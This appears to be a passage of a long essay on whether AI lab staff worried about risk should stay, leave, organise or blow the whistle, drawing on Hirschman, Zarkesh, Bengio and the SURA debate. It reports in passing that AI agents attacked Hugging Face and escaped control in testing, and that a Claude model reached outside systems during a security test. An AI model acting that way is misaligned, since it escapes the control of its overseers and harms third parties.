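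The $10 million figure is realistic only for some researchers. A lab would struggle to replace a leading expert in training models, and a rival would gain from hiring that person. Losing someone whose job is to look for reasons to delay launches may cost the lab much less, at least in the short run. Capabilities staff therefore have the most bargaining power, whether or not they worry about risk, and many safety staff have less. If each departure would cost the lab only $1 million, at least five people would have to threaten to leave together before a $4 million delay became the less expensive option.

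To influence a lab's plans, researchers also have to threaten to resign before they leave. Someone who leaves quietly for a better offer puts no pressure on the lab to change. Hirschman notes that voice (complaining) carries more information than exit (leaving), because people who complain explain what is wrong.

Some departures are also a form of voice. Hirschman contrasts emigrants who stop caring about the country they left with people who leave conspicuously in order to influence it. Researchers who publish their resignation letters are closer to the second group. Their departures can encourage those who stay to speak up, as in East Germany in 1989, when mass emigration led people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. Something similar happened on a small scale when Hubinger and Marks spoke up after Coxon's resignation.

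### When the staff sided with the chief executive

The largest threat by employees to leave an AI lab was in support of its chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid" with it. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that within days 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the three directors who still backed the dismissal reversed it and resigned. Altman soon returned.

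Safety was reportedly part of the dispute. Fortune (2023) cites anonymous sources who said that Altman and Sutskever, the chief scientist, disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit harm to the public. Sutskever sat on the board, and people believed he led the move against Altman. Yet he signed the staff letter and wrote that he had never meant to harm OpenAI.

The 97% of staff who signed the letter may have included people who were worried about AI. The letter accused the board of putting the company's mission at risk, and a worried employee could have agreed, since the collapse of OpenAI might just have moved its researchers and their work to Microsoft. Employees also faced pressure to conform. Fortune reported more than 500 signatures out of 700 employees, and the final count was 747 out of 770, so anyone deciding late was choosing whether to be one of the few who hadn't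 signed.

The staff also had little information about why the board had acted. In May 2026 Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer at the time of the board's action, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman* (Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She said he had not been telling the truth. Employees who knew of such things might have hesitated to sign, or might have wanted Altman back anyway.

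The threat to quit worked because almost everyone joined in and they all had somewhere to go. A worried minority has much less power. If the 23 people who didn't sign had threatened to quit over Altman's return, OpenAI would have risked losing only 3% of its staff.

### What happens where worried people gather

A lab that gathers worried people can expect some advantages. Yudkowsky mentions the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought that a science makes real progress only once its members share enough assumptions to stop explaining themselves to outsiders. A team that already accepts that a model might deceive its testers can start looking for deception. But as one reader replied to the essay, agreement speeds up a group whether or not it is heading in the right direction.

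Staff who worry about risk can also hold their leaders to promises more easily when there are many such staff. A lab that has recruited hundreds of people by promising to be careful risks losing many of them at once if it openly becomes careless. The threat of mass resignation, which helped bring Altman back to OpenAI, could then protect a safety policy.

The main danger is group polarisation, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has studied. When people who lean the same way discuss a subject, they tend to come away with a more extreme version of their original view. This can be reasonable, because a colleague's opinion is a kind of evidence. But it happens even when people exchange very little information, and groups often become more confident without learning anything new. People also tend to forget that their colleagues may have their own reasons for saying what they say.

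Evaporative cooling changes who is in the group and polarisation changes what they think, so the two can push average opinion in opposite directions. Lab Y's average level of concern fell from 9 to 8.5 when the three newcomers arrived, but a year of lunch conversations could bring it back to 9 or higher. At lab X, both effects lower concern, because the most worried people have left and those who remain mostly hear one side of the argument.

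Besides fearing AI, the staff of a cautious lab may believe that their own lab should be the one to build it. Discussion with like-minded colleagues could strengthen this belief as well as the fear.

Hirschman describes a related problem among immigrants to the United States. They had given up so much to get there that they felt they had to be happy, and they thought of America as the country of last resort, so they put off admitting any doubts. When their doubts grew too strong, some moved elsewhere within the country, some blamed themselves, and some demanded with unusual force that America live up to its ideals. Researchers who left OpenAI for Anthropic over safety may be in a similar position, since they have already changed labs once and have no obviously more careful lab to try next. If Hirschman is right, they will be slow to object but will do it forcefully when they do.

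Rapid growth can also make a cautious workforce less cautious on average. If the six people at lab Y, with an average of 8.5, hire six colleagues with an average of 4, the lab's average falls to 6.25 without anyone leaving. Amodei seems to fear something like this when he worries about people joining Anthropic for the money.

### Shaya Zarkesh's letter to Anthropic

The most detailed criticism of Anthropic's shared beliefs comes from Shaya Zarkesh, who joined in October 2024, rose to lead a team that built research infrastructure, and quit about three months before publishing an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). He doesn't accuse anyone of insincerity. He argues that Anthropic chooses altruistic people, that Amodei cares deeply about the world, and that this is partly how the trouble starts.

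People who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good can see keeping it ahead as altruistic, which makes it easier to justify giving up a safety principle that might slow it down. Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It later planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Zarkesh attributes such changes to competitive pressure and was disturbed by how strong a case the company needed before it would risk falling behind.

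Like Wu, Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors, and of Altman in particular, because a kinder view would make its own speed harder to defend. Employees also have a personal reason, since people who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to think their work may be doing harm. Zarkesh says he didn't see how far this had affected his own reasoning until he left. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, adds that he had called the culture a "hive mind" while working there.

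In this way, a group of very worried people could speed up what they fear. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has put pressure on OpenAI and Google to race, and has helped Chinese labs, which can train models on the outputs of better ones. He also thinks the company's hostility to competitors and to China has held back cooperation. Coxon describes much the same problem in a complaint about Anthropic's staff.

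Amodei's usual defence is what he calls a race to the top, in which the leading lab develops better safety methods and the others adopt them. Zarkesh replies that it is hard to lead by example once you have alienated the people you want to influence. For example, IT之家 reports that he complained about an essay in which Amodei gave only one sentence to an important safety disclosure by OpenAI. OpenAI had published figures on how well its models predict text, as a step towards a shared way of pacing development. Zarkesh calls the disclosure an olive branch, but admits that OpenAI may also expect to benefit if labs agree to use that measure.

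Another reply is that Anthropic's distrust may be justified. A company can benefit from thinking badly of its rivals and still be right about them. Murati's testimony would make a reasonable person wary of Altman, and Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI has a history behind it.

Anthropic has also made decisions to its own disadvantage, and Zarkesh credits it for them. It delayed training its next frontier model, moved many capabilities researchers to safety work and let outside evaluators into the company. A lab that always found a reason not to fall behind would have done none of this. Zarkesh says the bar for such decisions is very high but not impossible to meet, and these examples suggest that a lab with worried staff and leaders can still meet it.

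Zarkesh's own change of mind deserves some of the suspicion he directs at his former colleagues. In the months after he left Anthropic, he had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and became more convinced that he was right to leave. But someone who has just given up a job has a reason to reach that conclusion, and people who talk at length to a critic may not be typical.

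The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, an outside critic, takes a position between Anthropic's defence and the letter. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he describes the company's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence so far. Zarkesh shows convincingly how a lab's shared belief in its own good intentions could lead it to race, but one former employee can't show how much of Anthropic's behaviour that belief explains.

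### Where the objections are now

Departures have not removed dissent at OpenAI, which has publicly lost many safety researchers but still has some of the most visible internal arguments of any lab. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe one that the staff won. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers it risky to race towards AI that builds its own successors, and that he wants voluntary steps to slow down as well as binding rules for all companies. Zarkesh says that Anthropic's competitors have come to share many of its concerns.

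OpenAI has also gained some safety-minded people. Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, moved to OpenAI, according to VKTR, and Christiano joined its board. But a newcomer doesn't fully replace a veteran. Someone who arrived in 2026 wasn't there when the company made its promises to the Superalignment team, so is less likely to bring up those promises. The newcomer also owes the job to the leaders their predecessor criticised. Tracking each year how many people work on long-term risks, and how long they stay, would show whether OpenAI has replaced the people it lost.

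OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, a reminder that an employer can remove critics directly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty Democrats in the US House pressed the company about the dismissals and asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until there was independent oversight. The dismissals may have made other employees more careful about what they say, which would reduce open dissent without changing anyone's view of AI.

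In February 2026, employees of Google and its rival OpenAI published an open letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the US Department of War. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece 2026). The dispute wasn't about extinction, so the letter is weak evidence of how worried the signers were. But it shows that people can coordinate across labs, which makes it matter less that some of the worried employees have moved. DeepMind also still employs Shah, who discusses the risks in public, and many people at Google signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

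There is much less evidence about Meta, where some staff signed the same letter, and xAI, which was missing from it. If these labs never hired many people worried about AI risk, departures could not have removed much dissent.

Open disagreement at Anthropic is hard to judge. Hubinger and Marks speak freely about the danger of AI, but this takes less courage there than it would elsewhere because it is close to the company's official view. A real dissenter at Anthropic would say that the company should stop racing, or that OpenAI deserves more trust. Hubinger has come some way towards this by saying that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence. The people who have gone furthest, such as Coxon and Zarkesh, did so after leaving. That fits Zarkesh's description of a culture in which shared biases are hard to see from inside, though people anywhere find it easier to criticise a company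 that no longer pays them.

Dissent survives in the labs that worried people left, but it has gone from some parts of them, such as OpenAI's disbanded Superalignment team. It probably shrank at OpenAI in 2024, if Kokotajlo's estimate of the departures was right. It is doubtful that dissent there is still below its earlier level, because hundreds of OpenAI's staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, although the company had approved the letter and had grown a great deal by then.

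Some dissent has moved to Anthropic, but much of it now comes from outside the labs, through small non-profits, newspapers and personal websites. Researchers who leave the labs can speak freely without risking their jobs, but they lose access to plans and unreleased models, so they may not learn of a dangerous decision until their former colleagues have carried it out.

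## Whether worried staff should stay or leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, published an open letter asking worried employees to quit the frontier labs. He addressed the letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He makes three of the four usual arguments for leaving: safety work inside the companies doesn't slow the race enough, taking part distorts people's judgement, and there are better places to work. Others add that public resignations alert voters and lawmakers to the risks.

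Later that month the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, a case against such advice that set off weeks of argument. SURA, his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is the view that companies and countries worried about AI should stop building it even if their rivals carry on. Under SURA, their worried employees should quit too, whether they work on capabilities or safety, and even if they think their company is better than its competitors.

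Alexander wants a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts that it will happen. He calls everything else Plan C. If no pause comes, he thinks the outcome will depend heavily on how seriously the leading companies take alignment, and that they will need good safety teams. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander argues that SURA ruins the chances of Plan C for the sake of Plan A, and may not even help Plan A.

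### Whether safety work at a lab makes anyone safer

Bengio writes that the companies' safety efforts sometimes conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship, so those efforts don't slow the race enough. Some critics go further and say that safety work speeds it up. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) sets out their argument before rejecting the boycott. They argue that a lab has to make a model behave tolerably before releasing it, so everyday alignment work removes an obstacle to release. If the same methods fail on superintelligence, the work has only brought the danger closer. It may also have prevented a smaller accident that would have frightened governments into acting.

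The other side says researchers are learning things that might help with superintelligence. At the least, better methods might let people safely use an AI one or two generations more advanced than they otherwise could, and that AI could then help with alignment research.

Carlsmith's work on Claude's character at Anthropic could fit either description. A better-behaved Claude is easier to sell, and it is also safer if the good behaviour carries over to much stronger models. Nobody knows yet whether it will.

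Alexander thinks insiders can affect how much alignment work a company does. In a forum comment in *All of Scott Alexander's Comments + Replies*, he calls it almost trivial that AI companies are open to persuasion, since they have alignment teams and presumably hold budget meetings about them. But he assumes there a slow takeoff, with about a year in which big jumps in ability come months apart. If the jumps come days apart, insiders will have few chances to influence budgets.

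Plan C also needs the careful companies to be ahead, so that they can stop near the dangerous point and use their lead to work on safety. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to lead by less than a month. But CA23 grants that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, and that its commercial success gives it influence over policy.

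Bengio's premise therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Safety staff who fail to slow the race can still make the resulting models less dangerous. The premise is a reason to quit only if their work does more harm than good, or if they could do more good elsewhere.

### Whether taking part distorts judgement

Bengio cites his own career as evidence that people fool themselves. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that catastrophe was remote and that somebody would find a fix in time. When ChatGPT came out, he could no longer believe this. He hears something similar in Coxon's description of lab employees who accept that the race is happening, concentrate on their own work and try to make it as safe as they can.

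In *Galaxy brain resistance* (Vitalik, 2025), the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin suggests spotting such reasoning by asking how easily somebody could use a style of argument to defend whatever they had already decided to do. One style that fails his test is arguing that because AI will eventually automate the whole economy, people should hurry it along.

"If I don't do it, someone else will" is open to the same abuse, since it would excuse almost any job. Halberstadt asks in a footnote whether the argument for taking alignment jobs would also justify doing capabilities research. Halberstadt has no neat answer, but thinks capabilities research is obviously bad while alignment work is a borderline case, and that this difference is enough to decide the matter. The argument therefore depends on a separate judgement that the work itself is acceptable.

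Mowshowitz makes the moral objection more directly, arguing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have "a damn good reason" to continue. On this view, worried employees have to justify staying, and uncertainty about the case for leaving isn't enough.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) objects that Plan C relies on trusting one's own side to win. He uses one of Alexander's old essays against him. The essay distinguishes asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric ones, such as violence, which work equally well for anybody. He argues that racing to build powerful AI is symmetric, because a careless company can use the same chips and tell its staff the same story about needing to get there before the bad guys.

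Alexander agreed about bargaining in his reply, which Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone joins, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment seriously. If both fail, he doesn't think the better side should give up. He compares SURA to asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army, or asking a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

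Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the danger from the better side. In one of Pace's own comparisons, the government of Mexico learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it. A group of citizens is also arming, and plans to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government stopped the cartels, it would be very unlikely to reward the citizens.

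The right comparison depends on how dangerous the careful lab's own AI would be. If that AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone and a careless rival's had a 50% chance, the careful lab would look a lot like Ukraine. At 40% and 50%, it would look more like the citizens' militia. So two people who agree about the ethics of war could still disagree about whether to work at Anthropic if they estimate these risks differently.

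People outside the labs have motives too. Bengio runs a non-profit that needs researchers, so he benefits if they conclude they should leave. That doesn't refute him, but his motives deserve the same scrutiny he gives those of lab employees.

### What a resignation can achieve in public

Mowshowitz thinks it is obvious that quitting and raising the alarm works. A good recent example is Coxon's resignation, which drew public attention to AI safety, according to Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026). Within days, another Anthropic employee, Joe Benton, had also quit and was urging the public to demand more transparency from AI companies, Hindustan Times reported in *'We may not survive this'* (2026).

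Yglesias (2026) writes in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* that he did not think much of the news of Coxon's departure at first. The departure became a huge national story partly because it happened to follow the security breach at Hugging Face. Someone who resigns in a quiet month may get far less attention for the same sacrifice.

The evidence that resignations get attention is also much stronger than the evidence that they change policy. Perrigo describes a struggle to turn the warnings into action. Bengio doesn't expect governments to regulate in time, which weakens the case for resigning to make them do so. By October, the public was also hearing the same message from the heads of AI labs. Bengio says that Altman and Amodei gave speeches very like his own at the UN Security Council. After that, one more employee calling AI dangerous adds little information about the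 danger, although someone who resigns gives up much more than someone who gives a speech.

Alexander fears that telling people to quit could make even a global pause less likely. Mowshowitz disagrees, but less than his title suggests. He accepts that extreme versions of SURA could hurt Plan C and that the effect of a few more resignations isn't obvious. But he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help both plans.

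Halberstadt agrees that resignations can be powerful and uses this as an argument for joining. An employee who quits over a specific decision, ideally together with colleagues, will get more attention than an outsider who says they could have had a job at Anthropic but didn't want one. This only works if the employee does quit when there is good reason to.

### Better places to work

Bengio's alternative is LawZero, which he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design and doesn't scheme against people. He says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it and that it plans to raise billions more. His letter is partly, and openly, a job advertisement, in which he writes that LawZero and similar groups lack time and "people like you".

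He also grants that there are "real reasons to continue" at a lab, above all that employees have far more information and resources for changing things than the public does. He says he isn't judging those who stay, but asks them to reflect on whether they want to be part of the effort.

RationalElf, a commenter on Halberstadt's post, gives a better argument for working outside the labs than Bengio does. RationalElf guesses that staff at METR, which evaluates AI models, and at the advocacy group Encode reduce the risk more per person than the alignment teams at most companies do. These organisations are also short of talent, and probably only people who care about extinction can fill their jobs, whereas a lab can fill an alignment job with somebody who merely finds the work interesting. If that is right, worried staff are scarce and should take the jobs that only they can fill.

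Many people worried about AI risk seem to drift towards the labs anyway. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) describes an inside game, in which people build trust with a company and look for compromises, and an outside game of public pressure. Both are useful, but Douglas argues that money, status and careers pull too many people into the inside game.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. According to Douglas, it made one of its largest grants to get a seat on OpenAI's board, and it has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. Its chief executive and Carlsmith both left for Anthropic. Douglas has heard of people applying for safety fellowships mainly as a quick way into a lab, and of others who worry about antagonising Anthropic.

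Some of this is hearsay, and Douglas presents it as impressions. Carlsmith also fits the argument poorly. The team he led wrote long reports so that outsiders who didn't trust the funder could check its reasoning, so he is less likely than most to have drifted into a job without thinking about it. Still, if the pull exists, the labs have more worried people than the merits of lab work alone would attract, and the next worried person would probably do more good outside. Douglas asks for a rebalancing, which is less than Bengio asks for.

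### Who would take the job instead

According to the replacement argument, leaving changes little because the lab will hire somebody else. Halberstadt argues that a replacement for a member of the safety staff would be just as good at the job, since plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but wouldn't care about extinction. That person would work on what the employer wants, which is often fixing the current model's faults so that the company can release it.

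The argument depends on this difference in concern. If the replacement were just as able and worried, leaving would do no harm, and RationalElf points out that the person who left would then be free to do something else.

An invented example shows how large the difference could be. A worried alignment researcher spends 80% of a year on problems that matter for superintelligence and 20% on getting the next model ready for release. An equally able replacement does the reverse. The table gives the work done in that job over the year, in person-years.

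| What happens | Long-term safety work | Release work |
|---|---|---|
| The worried researcher stays | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A replacement starts at once | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A replacement starts after six months | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| The job stays empty | 0 | 0 |

People who think release work speeds up the race should worry most about the second row. If the lab replaces the researcher immediately, it loses most of the long-term work and gets four times as much release work. For them, quitting looks best when the job is hard to fill.

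What the researcher does next also matters. A full year on long-term safety at an outside organisation would more than make up for the 0.6 lost at the lab, unless work inside is worth much more because of the access it brings. A year in an ordinary programming job would make up for none of it. Halberstadt accepts this, and aims the advice at people whose alternative is a job outside AI safety.

RationalElf doubts that good replacements are waiting, arguing that alignment jobs at top companies sometimes stay empty or go to clearly weaker candidates. As partial evidence, RationalElf says that many people who hold such jobs are unreliable or have long unproductive spells. Halberstadt replies that this matters only to someone with reason to think they are much better than the next candidate, which is unlikely at companies that pay so well.

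The argument is different for capabilities staff. An engineer's worries about risk hardly change the work, because training code does the same thing whoever writes it. If the lab can easily replace the engineer, quitting barely slows it down, but staying achieves nothing useful through the work either. The remaining reasons to stay are influence over colleagues and the chance to notice something dangerous. An engineer who never objects has little influence to lose by leaving, and the moral case against taking part is strongest for capabilities work, so capabilities staff who are worried but silent have the weakest case for staying.

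Most of this doesn't apply to people with rare skills. If the best available replacement gets 70% as much done, the lab loses 30% of the original person's output for as long as the replacement has the job. A rare capabilities researcher who leaves the industry therefore slows the lab, but one who joins a rival also speeds up the rival. If a rare safety researcher leaves, the lab may be unable to hire someone as good. Both kinds of researcher have a lot of bargaining power, which they waste if they leave without first making a demand.

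Hiring a replacement can also create a vacancy elsewhere. If Anthropic replaces an alignment researcher with one from OpenAI, OpenAI may fill its own vacancy from a university or a non-profit. In effect, the person at the end of this chain replaces the researcher who left, and may be much less experienced than the one Anthropic hired.

### One resignation and a hundred

A lab may be able to replace any one worried employee who resigns, but not all of them. Suppose a lab has 100 safety staff, 60 of whom are worried about extinction, and 30 good applicants who are not. If 30 of the worried staff quit, the applicants can fill all their places, so each person who quit was right to expect a replacement. If all 60 quit, the lab is left with 70 safety staff, none of whom are worried.

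Publicity may also depend on how many people resign, though less predictably. Press coverage may decline over a series of forty resignations, but forty on the same day would probably be a major news story. A mass resignation could also deter the 30 applicants, making it harder for the lab to recover.

Alexander's strongest point is that people who think the risk is nonsense won't quit because Bengio asks them to, and companies that don't care about alignment won't stop because their rivals have. If only careful people and companies follow SURA, the race is left to the rest. Vitalik asks instead whether the world would be better if everyone acted on the same principle. If every group that trusts itself decides to race, they all end up racing one another. Vitalik's test covers every company and country, whereas Alexander considers only those likely to listen.

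Whether worried staff should stay or leave depends heavily on how great the danger is, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose all the safety staff at a careful lab are considering quitting in public. Assume that a pause has a 10% chance and would cut the risk of catastrophe to 5%. Assume also that, without a pause, their lab and a careless one are equally likely to build superintelligence first.

| | Safety work helps a lot | Safety work helps little |
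|---|---|---|
| Risk if the careless lab is first | 40% | 90% |
| Risk if the careful lab is first and safety staff stay | 20% | 80% |
| Risk if the careful lab is first and safety staff quit | 30% | 85% |
| Chance of a pause at which quitting breaks even | 25% | 13% |

In the first column, if worried staff stay, the average risk is 30% without a pause and 5% with one. The chance of a pause is 10%, so the total risk is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 30%, or 27.5%. If they quit, the average risk without a pause rises to 35%, and the chance of a pause has to rise to 25% to bring the total back to 27.5%. In the second column, the chance of a pause has to rise only to about 13%.

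Pessimists about alignment find SURA much more attractive because they think there isn't much in Plan C to lose. Mowshowitz says he respects this view but isn't fully convinced by it. He thinks Alexander's best point is that a large share of the good outcomes may come without a pause.

The figures are much smaller for one person. If the harm were spread evenly over 60 people, one resignation in the first column would have to raise the chance of a pause by about a quarter of a percentage point. Coxon's resignation might conceivably have done that, but few others could.

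If every worried employee stays whatever happens, executives learn that they can ignore them, and organisations such as METR and LawZero can't find staff. Neither "quit" nor "stay" works well as a rule for everybody, and it is probably best for some worried people to work inside the labs and others outside.

### Acting together without leaving

Employees who dislike both choices can stay and bargain as a group. Alexander argued for unionising AI staff in November 2026, and the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is another attempt at collective voice. A lone objector's main weakness is that a lab can replace them in a few months, and a group avoids this. OpenAI's researchers have already shown, without a union, that open criticism can make executives back down, at least over a political donation.

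Alexander's case relies partly on how scarce these workers are, but recent union drives elsewhere in the technology industry are discouraging. JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, two veterans of those drives, have written a book about them. According to Doctorow (2026), in *JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine's "Against Tech Oligarchy"*, the drives had some astounding early successes and then met ferocious resistance during Donald Trump's second term.

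In *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, Tan told Blanc (2026) that tech workers used to be in such demand that they could leave a job that treated them badly, so employers gave them perks, freedom and some say over the company's values. Tan said that from 2022, higher interest rates made employers less generous, and many also wanted to regain control over restless staff. They laid off AI ethics teams and content moderators, among others, and workers whose job is to raise objections were among the first to go.

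Judging by their pay, top AI researchers have far more bargaining power than most tech workers. But Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) attributes tech workers' loss of bargaining power to AI in particular, and the labs are trying to automate AI research. If they succeed, they will need their researchers least just when worried researchers would most want to stop them, so a union that takes three years to organise might come too late.

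Few white-collar workers in Silicon Valley have ever belonged to a union, though KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* suggests that AI and immigration enforcement are giving them new reasons to join. A union whose members joined to protect their jobs might not want to use its bargaining power to push for a pause that could eliminate some of those jobs.

American labour law gives worried staff limited help. It protects most private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union, but it excludes supervisors, which may rule out the many senior safety researchers who lead teams. Employers have to bargain with a union over pay, hours and conditions, but not over every business decision. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that a company didn't have to bargain over closing part of its operations, and a lab would surely argue that the same applies to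 a decision to train a model. DeepMind's staff in London come under British law instead.

A union could still bargain for terms that make it less risky for staff to object, such as the right to refuse a task on safety grounds, protection from dismissal for people who raise concerns, or a rule that lets people keep their unvested shares if they resign over a broken safety promise. These terms would not stop a training run, but they would make a threat to quit more believable.

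A less formal method is to set conditions in advance. Halberstadt advises people to state their red lines publicly before they join a lab, so that friends can hold them to account. This addresses Bengio's worry about motivated reasoning, since people set the limit before their salary and colleagues can influence their judgment. A useful red line has to be specific. "I will leave if the company releases a model that failed its own safety tests" leaves much less room for excuses than "I will leave if the company becomes reckless." Employees can't always make their reason for leaving public, though, because confidentiality agreements may cover the test results.

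Colleagues could also make their pledges depend on one another. Fifty researchers might each promise to resign if the lab breaks a commitment, but only if at least forty of the others resign too. Nobody would then give up a career for a protest too small to matter, and the lab would lose more people than it could replace from its applicants. The organisers would need to keep the list secret until it was long enough, or the lab might pressure or fire the signers one at a time.

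Employees who organise also need something realistic to demand. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In a better version, a company could stop its frontier training runs on its own terms and move the people involved to alignment and product work. If the other companies didn't follow, it could start training again. Worried staff could ask for that without asking their employer to give up the race permanently.

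Alexander prefers a conditional agreement, in which companies promise to pause if others do. Irving thinks this may not be easier to get, because each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which companies tend not to do. The researchers' pledge has a milder form of this problem. Forty resignations are easy to count, but the researchers would first have to agree that the company had broken its promise.

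## Whistleblowing when the worried staff have left

Outsiders can learn about some dangers at a lab only if somebody inside tells them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, although it had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If this is true, even a state with subpoena powers struggles to get a full list of incidents, and an employee who has seen that list could help it a great deal.

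### Reporting, resigning, leaking and signing

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger at one's employer to a board, a regulator or the public. A whistleblower needs more than an internal critic does, although people often use the word for both.

| | Knowledge | Willingness | Channel | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | Facts about a particular danger or breach | To risk a job and a career | Someone with the power to act | Against dismissal and lawsuits |
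| Resigning in protest | A general idea of the lab's plans | To give up pay and shares | An audience | The right to criticise a former employer |
| Leaking | Facts or documents | To risk discovery | Usually a journalist | Mostly anonymity |
| Signing a letter | An opinion | To disagree openly, or anonymously | Other signers | Mostly numbers |

Coxon resigned in protest and explained why in a public post. The post revealed no specific wrongdoing, so a regulator could not have opened a case based on it.

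A would-be whistleblower can know about a problem, be willing to raise it and have a channel for doing so, and still fail. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the *New York Times* reported that month that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. If the report is right, those employees had all three, but their warnings went to executives who had a reason not to listen.

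### How sorting changes the odds

Sorting mainly affects how willing staff are to report. Suppose 20 people at a lab know about a dangerous test result, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it to a regulator. The chance that at least one reports it is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Now suppose 15 of the 20 leave because they are worried, and are replaced by people who think the danger is exaggerated. If each newcomer has a 0.5% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report falls to 28%.

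The chance of two or more reports falls much further, from 26% to 4%. That could matter more, because a company can more easily dismiss one unhappy employee as mistaken than two who tell the same story.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how likely lab staff are to report anything. The gap between worried and unworried people also depends on what there is to report. An engineer who dismisses the risk of extinction may still object to lying to a regulator. If the newcomers each had a 4% chance of reporting a plain lie, the chance of at least one report would fall only from 64% to 58%. Evaporative cooling should therefore do most harm where the evidence needs interpreting, such as when a model behaves oddly in a test and colleagues disagree about whether the cause is deception or a bug.

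The calculation also assumes that each person decides independently, which is unlikely among colleagues who hear the same legal advice, own shares in the same company and see what happens to the last person who complained. Suppose that each of the original 20 has a 1% chance of reporting in half of all years, when the mood is bad, and a 9% chance in the other half, when it is good. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one report drops from 64% to about 52%. If all 20 always did the same thing, it would be 5%.

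Dependence between people's decisions can also help. People who know that 19 others have seen the same result may each wait for somebody else to act. After the departures, the five worried people who remain have fewer people to rely on and might feel more responsible. Each would need about a 17% chance of reporting to bring the chance of at least one report back to 64%. But they might equally conclude that they are on their own and look for another job.

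### Silence at a cautious lab

Whistleblowing may not be more common at the lab the worried staff joined, even though they understand the danger and probably talk about it every day. They may trust their leaders and think that reporting them would hurt the company most likely to handle AI well.

If trust and loyalty cut each person's chance of reporting from 5% to 1%, the chance that at least one of 20 worried people reports is 18%. That is lower than the 28% at the lab that lost most of its worried staff.

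Zarkesh described a culture at Anthropic in which employees saw keeping the company ahead as altruistic. An employee who believes that and then discovers a broken safety promise faces an unpleasant choice about whether to report it, because a report might slow Anthropic down and leave OpenAI in front. That employee could easily decide that the leaders must have had a good reason for breaking the promise.

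Hirschman thought loyalty made people more likely to complain, since they put off leaving and try to fix the organisation first. That may well be true of complaints to a manager, but a complaint to the state attorney general feels more like betrayal, so a loyal employee would probably make one only after everything else had failed.

If staff at a cautious lab report few problems to outsiders, it could therefore mean that the lab has few problems, that it fixes problems when staff raise them, or that its staff excuse them. A regulator would need to see the internal complaints to know which explanation is right. Anthropic has published some of its own failures, including a fourth case in which a Claude model reached outside computer systems during a cybersecurity test, as Lau and colleagues note. Publishing them is better than staying silent, but the company still chooses which incidents to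 describe.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

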